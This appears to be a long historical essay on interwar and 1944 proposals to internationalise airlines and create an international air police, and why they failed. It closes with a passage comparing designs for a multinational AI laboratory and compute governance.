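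The conference continued without Germany. In a letter reproduced in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1936), Henderson recalled that the steering committee had found governments too far apart for the General Commission to meet usefully. The committee left them to negotiate directly. In January 1934 Britain proposed adding a deadline to the study of civil aviation, giving the Permanent Disarmament Commission two years to find a way to abolish air forces. If the Commission failed, Germany could begin to build an air force and would reach parity with the leading air powers by the end of a ten-year convention. France would not agree to legalise German rearmament, and in April it ended the negotiations.

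The General Commission met for the last time between 29 May and 11 June 1934. On 8 June it adopted a French resolution that left the remaining work to four committees, on security, guarantees and supervision, air forces, and the arms trade. The committees on supervision and security both met within ten days, but the Air Committee did not (Hansard, 1934). In December, Eden told parliament that the Air Committee's chairman preferred not to call a meeting while the interested powers were still negotiating (Hansard, 1934).

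## Later designs, from the air police to the Chicago conference of 1944

While the Air Committee was inactive, private writers, most of them in Britain, took over the detailed work on internationalisation. Zaidi argues in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) that British proposals became more radical in the early 1930s partly because of national enthusiasm for aviation, not only fear of German bombers. According to Holman, the Labour Party's manifesto for the 1935 election, which it lost, promised to propose abolishing national air forces, placing civil aviation under international control and creating an international air police.

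### Noel-Baker's air police

In 1934 Philip Noel-Baker, who had assisted Henderson at the disarmament conference, published a plan for an air police in *Challenge to Death*, a collection of anti-war essays. He assumed that states would disband their air forces. The League would then recruit, equip and pay a single corps that owed allegiance to it alone. The corps would operate only in Europe at first.

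Recruits would come from all over Europe, probably under national quotas, and good salaries and pensions would attract able men. The chief of staff would come from a smaller country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust an officer from a rival. Noel-Baker wanted the main bases in small countries too, so that no powerful government could seize the League's aircraft and use them against a weaker neighbour. He suggested Sweden and Spain, and perhaps Austria, Switzerland and Greece. The hangars would be underground, safe from bombs and gas, with anti-aircraft guns and searchlights to defend them.

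He thought about 1,000 aircraft, more than the number of airliners in Europe, would be enough to begin with, at a cost of no more than £20 million a year. This was a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces, and they would share the police's cost by the formula they already used for the League's budget.

All the air police's aircraft would be fighters. Noel-Baker shared the common view that nobody could stop modern bombers, but he expected the police to face only converted airliners after disarmament. The record of the Ju 52, an airliner used as a bomber in the Spanish Civil War, later partly supported his view.

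In peacetime, detachments of the air police at aerodromes across the continent would watch for signs that civil aircraft were being converted into bombers. In a crisis, the police could observe troop movements, carry negotiators or patrol a demilitarised zone. If war came, they would intercept raiders and attack the raiders' aerodromes. Noel-Baker considered attacks on aerodromes their strongest weapon, because an aggressor without an air force could not defend its aerodromes and would lose its makeshift bombers almost at once.

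The choice of bases made these tasks harder. Many fighters of 1934 had a range of about 500 km, and Berlin is more than 300 km from the southern tip of Sweden, so such a fighter based in Sweden could not have flown to Berlin and back. Noel-Baker asked for aircraft that were faster than the best airliners and could also fly further, but designers did not achieve this combination in a single-seat fighter until the Second World War. The detachments would have been close enough, but those in Germany or France would have been within reach of the governments they were watching.

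If an aggressor kept bombing cities despite every warning, Noel-Baker expected the League to "mobilise the civil aircraft of the outside world" and bomb the aggressor's cities until the attacks stopped. He called this a desperate measure. The historical study *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* treats it as an inconsistency in the idea of an air police. The League would have been converting airliners into bombers, which the police existed to prevent. An equally serious practical difficulty was that someone would have had to store the bomb racks and train the crews beforehand.

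Other advocates wanted a more aggressive force. Philip Mumford, a former RAF officer, thought that interceptors would inevitably attack military targets and that the League should plan for this. L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore, did not rule out bombing cities. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, and Charlton wanted about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force. At Noel-Baker's cost per aircraft, this fleet would have come to £60 million a year, so an air police was cheap only if countries had already given up their air forces.

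Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, suggested in 1934 that an international force could also take over police bombing in places such as Waziristan, on India's North-West Frontier. Britain's insistence on keeping its own bombers for this work had caused much trouble at Geneva. Attlee's proposal would have removed the need for them, but the League would have been bombing villages on behalf of an empire.

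### World Airways

Jonathan Griffin, the editor of *Essential News*, was secretary of a committee that started from the airlines instead. He summarised its scheme in *Britain's Air Policy* (1935). The transport ministers of the states at the disarmament conference would form an International Directorate of Aviation to oversee a corporation, World Airways, with "exclusive ownership of all present and future aircraft and aerodromes". Taken literally, this wording included even light aircraft owned by flying clubs. France would have left light aircraft to their owners and airfields to governments.

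World Airways would fly the main routes, and the Directorate could allow private companies to run lesser ones. Governments could subsidise only World Airways. No country could supply more than 10% of the staff, a more precise limit than the "equitable proportion" in the French scheme.

Under this cap, no government could have counted on the crews to hand over the fleet. The cap would also have disrupted the countries with the most airmen. Luft Hansa and the French companies together employed about 44% of the pilots on the European network in 1932. The disruption would have been greater for American airlines, which flew far more than any others. Unless the Directorate classed most American routes as minor, foreigners would have had to replace many of the pilots flying between American cities.

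The public would buy shares in World Airways at post offices, much as they had bought war bonds. The corporation would not be allowed to insure its property against war losses, so that "the man in the street" would lose money even from a war between other countries. The idea was ingenious but probably a weak deterrent. The shares would have depended mainly on subsidies, and few people would have owned enough to affect their view of a war. The arrangement might even have weakened the League. If World Airways had bombed an aggressor, its shareholders would have borne the loss of any aircraft shot down, which would have given them a reason to oppose the operation.

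In a crisis, World Airways could withdraw from the countries involved, a safeguard the French scheme lacked. This would have worked only if the order to withdraw came before the host government closed the aerodromes.

Once war broke out, a two-thirds majority of the signatories not at war could declare a country guilty of aggression and order World Airways to act against it. If all sixty or so states at the conference had signed and two were fighting, the order would have needed about 39 votes. According to Holman's summary, the majority had to include the members of the League Council. If this meant every member not at war, each of them would have had a veto. Even without vetoes, collecting that many votes would probably have taken longer than the first air raids.

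Griffin thought that the more completely states internationalised their airlines, the less they would need an international air force to guard against misuse. Most other advocates wanted both, in case a government seized its part of the joint fleet.

### The super-state and national needs

J. M. Spaight, a lawyer and Air Ministry official, thought that all such plans proposed an air force before there was a political authority able to command it. He wrote in 1928 that the League "must become a super-State" before it could have an air force, which meant that at least Europe would have to federate first. In 1932 he added that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, and cited the failed treaties of 1923 and 1924 as evidence. He preferred regional pacts like Locarno, under which national air forces would combine against an aggressor. His ministry favoured a strong national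 bomber force and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the League of the 1930s did lack the authority to command an air force.

David Davies replied that an international force would take nothing more from members, because they had already given up the "so-called right to go to war except under certain conditions" when they signed the Covenant. This was a good answer to a government that wanted to be free to start a war, but less convincing to one that wanted to stay out. The Covenant let each member decide whether to send its forces, while a standing League force could have fought with a member's money and citizens without asking that member again. Davies tried to limit the League's power in other ways, by barring his force from intervening in members' domestic affairs and having it protect only states that contributed to it.

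He also argued with the Air League, a British pressure group for air power, which held in 1934 that an air police was unnecessary because the Covenant already provided for military sanctions. Davies argued that the League of Nations' failure to stop Japan in Manchuria in 1931 proved the threat of sanctions was too weak to deter anyone. But Spaight could have used the same example against him, because the governments that did nothing about Manchuria would also have controlled the air police and might have been just as reluctant to send it against Japan. A force already paid for would at least have been easier to use than one each government had to assemble.

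Griffin dismissed the super-state as a "nebulous nightmare". He thought people were afraid of officials interfering in everyday life, and he denied that anyone could build the organisation such interference would require. This was a reasonable defence of World Airways in peacetime, when it would only have run an air service. But it did not address Spaight's concern about the power to order an attack, which Griffin's two-thirds vote would have created.

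Harold Balfour, a Conservative member of parliament and wartime flying ace, objected in 1935 that civil aviation was becoming more important in peace and war, and that Britain was in no position "to surrender our own right to develop on our own lines". Britain wanted long routes to India, Africa and Australia, which a foreign majority might have thought wasteful. World Airways only partly met this objection, because private companies could have run minor routes but the Directorate would have decided which routes were minor. Balfour's argument also supported international control, because if Britain wanted its own airlines partly for their usefulness in war, its neighbours had good reason not to leave them in British hands.

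The pacifist Helena Swanwick also warned that a government that expected the League to rule against it might attack before the air police could move. This danger would have been greatest under a slow voting system like Griffin's, which gave an aggressor warning and time to act on it.

After the Munich agreement of 1938, Charlton gave up hope of an international force in time for the next war and called for faster British rearmament. In 1941 George Orwell accepted that H. G. Wells was right to want world control of the air, but complained that "the whole question is how we are to get it". He wrote that none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to such control. By 1944 Spaight had become an enthusiast, calling the bomber the ideal weapon against aggression and hoping that the wartime alliance would become a new international society. This was less of a reversal than it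 seems, because the alliance appeared to offer the authority he had thought the League lacked.

### Australia and New Zealand take up the idea

In January 1944 ministers from Australia and New Zealand met in Canberra and agreed to support an international authority for the main air routes, as the press report *Civil Aviation* (1944) records. They wanted the authority to own the aircraft and fly them between countries, while each country kept control of its internal services.

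*Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), an Australian Government cable to the New Zealand prime minister that September, gave two reasons for seeking an international agreement. It would provide security against "the possible misuse of civil air fleets" and prevent a ruinous race to dominate the world's air commerce. H. V. Evatt, the Australian minister for external affairs, was blunter about the second reason. In *Evatt to Bruce* (1944), he cited the American attitude to a British air service to South America as proof that Australia needed either the maximum international control or routes run by Commonwealth governments.

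The United States had by far the largest capacity to build transport aircraft, because Britain had concentrated on fighters and bombers during the war. A wartime British government report described the choice as between Americanisation and internationalisation, and favoured internationalisation as better for Britain. Zaidi's *Wings for Peace* (2021) finds that British internationalists, too, designed their plans partly to protect British aviation from American competition.

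The Australians did not expect to win. By September they knew that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed an international airline, and believed that China did too. In October Arthur Drakeford, the minister for civil aviation, sent his prime minister a list of four aims that the two countries would pursue in order. It appears in *Drakeford to Curtin* (1944):

1. An international authority that owned the aircraft and operated the main routes.
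2. Failing that, an authority with executive and economic powers over routes.
3. If the conference agreed only on technical matters, a single government-owned airline for the British Commonwealth.
4. If the Commonwealth could not agree on one airline, separate national airlines on routes that a joint council would assign.

The fallbacks show that the two governments had prepared in case their first choice was rejected. But they probably did prefer international ownership, since they ranked it first in a top-secret letter, where they had no one to impress.

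### The debate at Chicago

The conference met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. More than fifty countries took part. The United States, as host, did not invite Germany or Japan. The Soviet Union refused to attend, and The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944) described the conference as weakened from the beginning by its absence. The main proposals differed over who would own the airliners and how much power an international body would have.

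| Government | Who would own airliners on international routes | Powers of the international body |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand | The international body | Operate the main routes |
| Canada | National airlines | License services and, if necessary, fix their frequency and fares |
| United Kingdom | National airlines | Apply agreed rules on frequency, national shares and minimum fares |
| United States | National airlines | Set technical standards and give advice |

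Only Australia and New Zealand were proposing internationalisation. *International Authority Proposed* (1944) reports that Drakeford wanted the authority to be an organ of the planned world security organisation. He argued that sanctions would be easier to apply if all nations jointly owned and controlled the aircraft. Daniel Sullivan, the minister who led New Zealand's delegation, warned that competition between private and national interests in aviation would cause another war.

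This was a weaker security argument than the French one of 1932. The conference dealt only with civil aviation, so the proposal came without any plan to abolish air forces. The Allies had thousands of heavy bombers by then, and an airliner from the Sydney to London route would have added almost nothing to them. Domestic services, including the huge American network, would also have stayed in national hands.

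A week into the conference, the main committee debated the proposal. Brazil moved an amendment, seconded by Ecuador, that endorsed international ownership as an objective but called it premature. Adolf Berle, the head of the American delegation, supported Brazil. He praised the proposal's two sponsors for raising the matter, but said that nations could not yet entrust so much to an international body because "the instrument is still not fashioned." Like Spaight, Berle thought that a trusted international authority had to exist before it could own or command aircraft.

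L. Welch Pogue, the American official in charge of airline regulation, later recalled that the Americans also had practical objections. They thought that government administration would be inefficient and, above all, that crews and staff from every member country would produce a Tower of Babel. Griffin had wanted mixed staff for security. The airlines of Denmark, Norway and Sweden showed that a joint airline could work when they formed SAS in 1946, but these countries were friendly neighbours with similar languages.

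Afghanistan strongly supported international ownership. France did too, which surprised the conference even though France had proposed much the same in 1932. Brazil's amendment passed on a voice vote. Drakeford (1944), in *Drakeford to Forde*, told his government that a number of other states had dissented, but the Grey River Argus's *N.Z.-Australian Proposal* (1944) reported that only Australia and New Zealand voted against the amendment. Nobody counted the votes, and Drakeford had an interest in making support for international ownership look broad, but the Afghan and French speeches make his account plausible.

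The French delegate, Max Hymans, then asked the conference to study international ownership on just one main route, to show that it could work. The chairman ruled this out of order. The idea was sensible, because a trial would have tested the objections about efficiency and mixed crews at little expense, though it could not have shown whether a great power would seize the aircraft in a war.

Some observers expected the proposal to return if the British Labour Party came to power. Labour won the election of July 1945, but in February 1946 its government signed the Bermuda Agreement with the United States, which left routes between the two countries to national airlines.

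### What the conference created

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, opened for signature on 7 December and took effect on 4 April 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common standards for matters such as airworthiness, licensing and air traffic control. ICAO owns no airline and does not assign routes. Until ICAO came into being, a provisional body "of a technical and advisory nature" did its work under the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944).

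The Convention confirmed that each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace. In Article 4, states promised not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the Convention's aims, but the Convention provided no inspectors to look for bomb racks and gave no one the right to requisition airliners. Article 77 allows states to set up joint airlines. ICAO therefore fell short of the supervision that Britain had favoured in 1933, at least on military use.

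The conference could not agree on who should fly where, or how often. Drakeford explained in a cable of 5 December (*Drakeford to Forde*, 1944) that delegates had put the commercial questions into two separate, optional agreements. One gave airlines the right to cross a country and to land there for fuel or repairs. The other added rights to carry passengers and goods, including between two foreign countries. Few states accepted the second, and governments settled most routes in bilateral deals. New Zealand's delegate told a later assembly in Montreal that his country still believed in international ownership but did not expect progress on it there.

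ICAO's technical work has been very successful, and the organisation now has 193 member states. Governments gave it authority over standards because every airline benefits when pilots and controllers follow the same rules, and no country has to give up its aircraft to get that benefit.

The military idea lasted slightly longer. The United Nations Charter of 1945 provided for member states to keep national air force contingents ready for joint action, which was close to what Cecil had suggested in 1922. According to Holman, the Cold War ended any prospect of an international air force within a few years.

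### International ownership without Germany

When the Chicago conference voted in 1944, Germany was close to defeat and had no say, yet most governments still would not accept international ownership of airlines. This suggests that the 1932 proposals would not have had a good chance even if Germany had stayed in the disarmament conference.

The rejection of an international airline at Chicago in 1944 does not prove that the 1933 proposal would have failed if Germany had stayed in the Disarmament Conference. The 1933 proposal tied a European airline to the abolition of bombers, which offered governments much more security than the 1944 plan for an airline on the world's trunk routes. The United States also had more to lose in 1944, when it expected to dominate the market, than in 1933.

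But the other powers' positions had hardly changed. France supported international ownership on both occasions. Britain preferred rules for national airlines, though by 1944 its rules concerned fares and flight frequencies instead of bombing. The United States had the most civil aircraft in both years and was unwilling to share control of them, though its reasons had changed from geography to commerce.

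## Why the proposals failed

Historians have mostly argued about which government wrecked the disarmament conference, and airlines are a small part of that debate. The debate is still relevant to the airline proposals, because every serious one was part of a larger bargain over armaments.

### The historians' debate on blame

The first accounts blamed France. Major-General A. C. Temperley, the British delegation's military adviser, wrote in 1938 that he could not "acquit France of a fair share of the blame". John Wheeler-Bennett had taken a similar view in his 1934 history. According to Davies, both men thought Tardieu had thrown away an opportunity in April 1932. The German Chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, had offered to accept the existing limits on Germany's offensive weapons if other countries adopted them too. In return, he wanted to double Germany's army to 200,000 men and shorten their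 service. MacDonald and Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, thought this could be the basis of a settlement. Tardieu did not come to Geneva to discuss it, pleading laryngitis, and a month later President Hindenburg dismissed Brüning.

Maurice Vaïsse, the leading French historian of the conference, defended France in 1981 by describing the constraints on it. Germany had invaded France twice since 1870, and French intelligence knew that Germany was secretly rearming. French governments lasted nine months on average, and only the Socialists and Communists would disarm without new guarantees. "How could it have been otherwise?" Vaïsse asked. In 1993 Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching shifted much of the blame to Britain. They argued that the cabinet's refusal of new European guarantees "effectively killed the conference before it had started". Temperley had criticised both this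 refusal and police bombing, but denied that either had caused the conference to fail.

Davies goes further than Vaïsse and argues that France conceded more than any other great power. His evidence for the concessions is good, but France had started with the longest list of demands, so it had more to give up. Davies accepts that France's concessions may have come too late. He thinks that after Brüning fell, Germany was unlikely to accept any agreement that did not let it rearm at once.

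The traditional case against France is weak on airlines. France wanted international airlines more than any other great power did, whatever its motives. Brüning's terms, as Davies reports them, dealt with soldiers and weapons. If Tardieu had gone to Geneva and accepted them, governments would still have had to decide what to do about airliners.

### Guarantees for France

British ministers understood the French position and refused the guarantees anyway. The evidence comes from Scovill's 1972 thesis, *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, which used cabinet papers that had recently become public. On 31 March 1932 Simon advised the cabinet that the conference could not succeed without French support, which France would not give without further security. He expected a flat refusal to be disastrous but saw no alternative, because British voters disliked open-ended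 promises and the Dominions strongly disapproved of them. On 5 April a committee of more than half the cabinet agreed to make no new commitments. It also asked Simon to delay an open clash between France and Germany for as long as he could.

The American refusal was just as firm. In May 1934 the chief American delegate, Norman Davis (1934), said in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that the United States would not make "any commitment whatever to use its armed forces". He argued instead that if states abolished heavy mobile guns, tanks and bombers, an invader would have little chance against a fortified defender, so disarmament would itself provide the security expected from a guarantee. This argument was reasonable for land warfare but weaker for air warfare, because abolishing bombers would have left airliners as the best substitute, and the United States would not accept international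 control of its own airliners.

The quarrel over guarantees only partly explains the failure. France had stopped asking Britain and the United States for new guarantees by September 1933, and there was still no agreement. The quarrel also does not explain why Britain preferred supervising airlines to owning them jointly, since joint ownership might have reduced French fears and therefore what France demanded of Britain.

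If Britain had promised early in 1932 to fight for France, Tardieu would have lost his main reason for refusing to disarm. A partial agreement might well have followed while Brüning was still in office. But Germany, still bound by the Versailles restrictions, would then have faced a stronger alliance and would have pressed its own claim harder.

### German equality

Germany walked out of the conference twice over equality, and the first walkout, though short, damaged the airline proposals. The French plan of November 1932, which proposed a European air transport union, appeared while Germany was away. The conference could not discuss it until the following year, after Hitler had become Chancellor.

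Equality for Germany should have been easier to arrange in the air than on land. Germany could become equal on land only if its army grew or the French army shrank a great deal, whereas abolishing air forces, which Germany had proposed, would have made it equal in the air at once. Germany would have lost Luft Hansa under internationalisation, but France would have lost its airlines on the same terms. The obstacle was that the countries with air forces were reluctant to give them up.

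Germany's claim to equality also does not explain why the Air Committee stalled. The other powers had recognised that claim in principle in December 1932. Germany was back at the conference when the committee got into difficulty over civil aviation in February and March 1933, and did not leave for good until October.

Granting Germany equality promptly in the spring of 1932 might have helped Brüning and kept Germany at Geneva, but it would not have settled whether governments should inspect airlines or merge them. Granting equality after January 1933 would probably have achieved very little, because Hitler's government wanted its own air force and had begun to prepare one.

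### American civil aviation

Lord Londonderry, the British Air Minister, predicted American opposition months before Gibson refused control in February 1933. In memoranda to the cabinet in May and June 1932, he cited the enormous growth of civil flying in America and elsewhere, and argued that some countries would not let a treaty hold it back. His forecast was correct, although he made it while looking for reasons to keep the Royal Air Force.

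Canada shared the American objection and told London in June 1932 that the French proposals were not feasible. Its representative said Canadians used aircraft for many purposes across a vast country, and he doubted that international control of them was workable. Large countries with long internal routes stood to give up a great deal for protection against bombers that could not reach them.

Their refusal made a worldwide ban on air forces much harder to reach, but it does not explain why Europe did nothing. Even if Gibson had accepted international control, Britain and France would still have disagreed about what it meant.

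### Britain, its airlines and its empire

British ministers feared that Britain would be at a disadvantage in a world without air forces. In January 1932 a cabinet committee advised that air supremacy would pass to the country with the strongest civil aviation, and was certain that this would not be Britain. Holman, citing David Carlton's 1966 study of civil aviation in British air disarmament policy, notes that Groves had already warned in 1922 that British airlines were few and weak compared with their continental rivals. In April 1932 Londonderry put the British civil fleet at 35 aircraft and the French at 269.

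These figures were a good argument for internationalisation, which would have taken the 269 aircraft out of French hands. But on 5 April, nine days before France explained its airline scheme in detail, ministers on the cabinet's disarmament committee agreed that internationalising civil aviation was impracticable. According to Scovill, the leaders of the air service feared that France would have too much influence over an international service. They had some grounds for this fear, since France paid far more in airline subsidies than Britain did and was about to suggest linking aircraft orders to contributions.

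The cabinet was less settled than Eden's later answers in parliament implied. On 11 May it asked Simon for a proposal to abolish air forces and restrict civil aviation. He produced a draft convention whose title included "the Internationalisation of Civil Aviation". On 6 June Baldwin told a meeting of ministers and Dominion representatives that the idea was his. The Home Secretary and Lord Snowden, the Lord Privy Seal, backed it without reservation. So did the ministers for the army and navy, although their departments warned that they might need more troops and cruisers if they lost their aircraft. Londonderry opposed it, and Sir Samuel Hoare, the Secretary of State for India, was mostly against it. South Africa wanted to keep a squadron for internal policing. The meeting ended without a decision, and the policy Baldwin announced on 7 July included neither abolition nor internationalisation.

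Noel-Baker later claimed that Baldwin and Simon had wanted to abolish air forces and that Londonderry had defeated them. Scovill rejects this because neither Baldwin nor Simon had firmly committed himself, and many people in the government, in India and in the Dominions shared Londonderry's doubts. Scovill is right that Londonderry was not alone, but four ministers supported the plan in June, and a stronger lead from Baldwin might have carried it through the cabinet. That was probably the closest Britain came to accepting international airlines.

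The dispute over police bombing explains less of the failure than its notoriety suggests. In the two days before Hoover's plan of 22 June 1932, the British, French and American delegations agreed to prohibit bombing except near military operations. The French and Americans also accepted that action against raids and disturbances in colonies and mandated territories had to be exempt. The Americans had changed their minds by May 1933, but the three governments had shown that they could accept the exemption when they wanted an agreement.

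The exception did more harm to the larger plan of abolishing air forces. Hoare pointed out that if India or South Africa kept aircraft for police work, France would insist on keeping its own in North Africa, and could quickly move them to Europe. Britain could have removed this difficulty by policing its frontiers with troops, at considerable expense, but that would not have brought agreement on who should run the airlines any closer.

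Britain's imperial routes gave it a stronger reason to reject a worldwide air service than to reject a European one. The French plan of November would have left most of the length of these routes unaffected. Britain's continued preference for supervision therefore probably had more to do with its distrust of France and its refusal of the guarantees France had attached to the plan.

### The Air League's campaign

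The Air League of the British Empire, the main British lobby for air power, at first stayed out of the argument. It had been trying to look less militarist and concentrating on civil flying, and had lost two prominent members over this in 1931. That December its executive committee decided to take no action on the conference. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* records that the committee considered the subject "beyond the scope and capabilities of the League".

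The League changed course in November 1932. Frederick Guest, a member of parliament who had chaired the League that spring, asked MacDonald whether the government could abolish the air force without the permission of the House of Commons. MacDonald answered that final consent remained with the House, but that the government must be free to negotiate. The League was not satisfied, so it and two other bodies sent a memorandum to the newspapers and every member of parliament, arguing that abolishing military aircraft and internationalising civil aviation would endanger Britain and prevent it from carrying out its imperial duties.

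Noel-Baker told a royal commission in the mid-1930s that the campaign by "air interests" had been a "principal factor" in defeating air disarmament, but the dates do not support this claim. Ministers judged internationalisation impracticable seven months before the memorandum, while the League was silent. Britain made its conditional offer to abolish its air force nine days after the memorandum's date. The League argued hardest against an international air police in 1934, when the Air Committee had already been idle for a year.

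*Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* suggests that the League gave the Air Ministry some evidence of public support to use against its critics in the cabinet and the Foreign Office, but does not credit the League with changing any specific decision on disarmament. The suggestion is plausible, though the public was mostly on the other side. In the Peace Ballot of 1934 and 1935, an unofficial national poll, more than nine million people voted for abolishing military aircraft by international agreement and more than a million voted against. Opponents of control did not always agree among themselves. Moore-Brabazon, who had challenged MacDonald over civil aviation in May 1933, supported an international air police by the following January.

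The Air Ministry had its own access to the cabinet, and Londonderry used it constantly. He warned that merely discussing abolition would put the air force under a "kind of suspended death sentence" and damage recruiting. Opposition from inside the government thus influenced policy much more directly than the Air League did.

### Who would decide on war

Simon's advice to the cabinet and Norman Davis's statement at Geneva came from the same reluctance to let foreigners decide when their countries would fight. J. F. C. Fuller, a British military theorist of the far right, had put it more crudely in 1923, when he wrote that a nation relying on an international police force for the security of its honour was "a kept-woman among nations".

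The reluctance had limits, since Britain's promise at Locarno showed that a government could bind itself in advance when it knew which frontier it was defending. An international body could also have run the Paris to Berlin service every day without deciding anything about war. Governments that refused even this must have had other reasons, such as the cost to their own airlines.

But if Germany or France had seized the aircraft on its aerodromes, the other members would still have had to decide whether the seizure was the start of an attack, and then send forces or do nothing.

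Schemes that were easier for governments to accept tended to offer weaker protection. In 1935 Squadron Leader R. E. G. Fulljames proposed an international air force made up of separate national contingents. This seemed more acceptable because each government would give up less, but a government could also have recalled its own contingent more easily. Charlton wanted men of all nationalities in every unit, which would have made a recall much harder and the scheme harder for governments to accept.

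Zaidi's *The Shape of Things to Come* helps to explain why British internationalists persisted. In the early 1930s they moved beyond disarmament and hoped to transform relations between states through aviation. They expected aircraft to give the League authority, but governments wanted the League to have that authority before they handed over any aircraft. Support for the internationalists also grew too late to help the negotiators. The League of Nations Union, the largest British organisation of its kind, adopted a version of the proposal for an international air force in November 1934, five months after the General Commission's last meeting.

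If governments had trusted a common body to decide on war, France would have had its guarantee and the seizure of a few airliners would have been much less frightening. A European agreement would have been far more likely, even though Germany would still have wanted equality and the Americans would still have wanted to run their own airlines.

### Temporary and lasting obstacles

The most important obstacle was therefore the refusal to let others decide on war, which in 1932 took the form of the dispute over French guarantees. British distrust of an international airline came second, because France did not want a joint service without Britain, whereas Europe could have built one without the United States. Germany's demand for equality determined when the conference collapsed, and after Hitler came to power it made failure almost certain. American resistance was a greater obstacle to a worldwide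 scheme than to a European one, and the dispute over police bombing mattered least.

Some of these difficulties were specific to the period. Germany was demanding release from the Treaty of Versailles, and its new government was preparing to rearm whatever the answer. Few later negotiations would depend on whether the British Empire could bomb villages on its frontiers. Simon also hoped that progress at Geneva would make the United States more generous over war debts, but this motive weakened once Hoover declined to cancel them.

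Other difficulties would have troubled the scheme in almost any decade, as the vote at Chicago in 1944 suggests. The country with the largest aviation industry would have had to hand over the most, and it had the least to gain if it was far from its rivals. The members that paid the most could expect the most influence, which gave the others a reason to stay out. A government could also seize any of the aircraft that were on its soil.

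The proposals also stalled over whether the principle or the plan should come first. On 14 March 1932 the Air Commission decided that it could not study internationalisation until the General Commission had accepted the principle. Two days later the General Commission sent the question back without accepting or rejecting it. Governments did not want to commit themselves before they had seen a workable plan, and their experts could not draw one up without knowing how much control the governments would give up.

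## Plans for a multinational AI laboratory

Researchers who want several states to build advanced AI together have also had to work out their plans before any government has accepted the principle. The main designs date from 2023 onwards. They range from a shared research centre, which would leave companies free to carry on as before, to a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on the most capable systems.

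### Models, weights and training compute

A modern AI system is built around a model, a network with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train the model by running text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. They can then run many copies at once, or sell access over the internet without letting customers see the weights. But anyone who copies the weights can run or alter the model without paying to train it.

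Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most plans for a joint laboratory concern more advanced systems, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many proposals try to regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can stop a customer from obtaining chips, regulators can measure computing power, and a handful of companies dominate several stages of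 chip production.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations (a 3 followed by 23 zeros) to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many, to train its successor GPT-4. He thought a training run of 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030, at a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could afford that alone, which is the main economic argument for sharing the expense.

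### Building, limiting and inspecting

A joint laboratory is different from an agreement to stop or supervise AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states prohibit superintelligence rather than build it together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) justifies the ban by arguing that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would limit training compute worldwide. Belfield also proposes an inspection agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries without adequate rules.

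A state could join all of these without sharing any chips, and a group of states could build a laboratory together without restricting anyone else. Some designs combine the two, because a joint laboratory that worked slowly would otherwise be overtaken by its competitors. This combination is harder to negotiate than a ban alone, since governments must also agree on who will own and direct the laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist even for the ban.

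The table below compares the four main designs for joint development.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | US-led allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Depends on the version | Any state | US allies and Western companies | Nine founders, then other states and large companies |
| What outsiders may not do | Nothing | Train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | No ban, but they may be unable to buy the newest chips | Train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission |
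| Who holds the chips and weights | The centre | The consortium, at an isolated site | The project, in the United States | The project, with half its computing in the United States and the weights divided among the founders |
| How votes are cast | Not settled | Not specified | The United States decides after consulting others | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States |
| Who pays | Member states | Member states, by no stated formula | The United States, allies, companies and investors | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
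| How compliance is checked | No ban to enforce | Cloud companies block large runs, and states verify one another | Control of chip sales, possibly with international inspection | Oversight of large runs, and loss of trade for violators |

### A shared research centre

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As Belfield explains, its members pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council and pays mainly according to its national income. A "CERN for AI" could adopt the same rules, but the phrase covers several projects. Belfield found in 2024 that nobody had systematically evaluated the details of any of them.

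*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible institutions. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to advanced models they need to study how to make AI safe. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or distribute advanced AI for countries that cannot afford their own, much as the alliance Gavi does for vaccines.

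Both could start small and would need no inspectors. But the Safety Project would depend on companies letting it study their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories developing dangerous systems. The Collaborative would have to distribute a technology with military uses without helping anyone misuse it. Because outsiders would not be bound by its rules, such a centre would have little effect on a race between the largest companies or between the United States and China.

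Belfield also objects that rival states can share CERN because particle physics has few military applications, whereas he regards frontier AI as a strategic asset. A centre that worked only on safety would partly avoid this difficulty, but some safety research could also make models more powerful. For example, a method of getting the same performance from a smaller, more understandable model might make the largest models much more capable if applied to them.

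### An exclusive consortium

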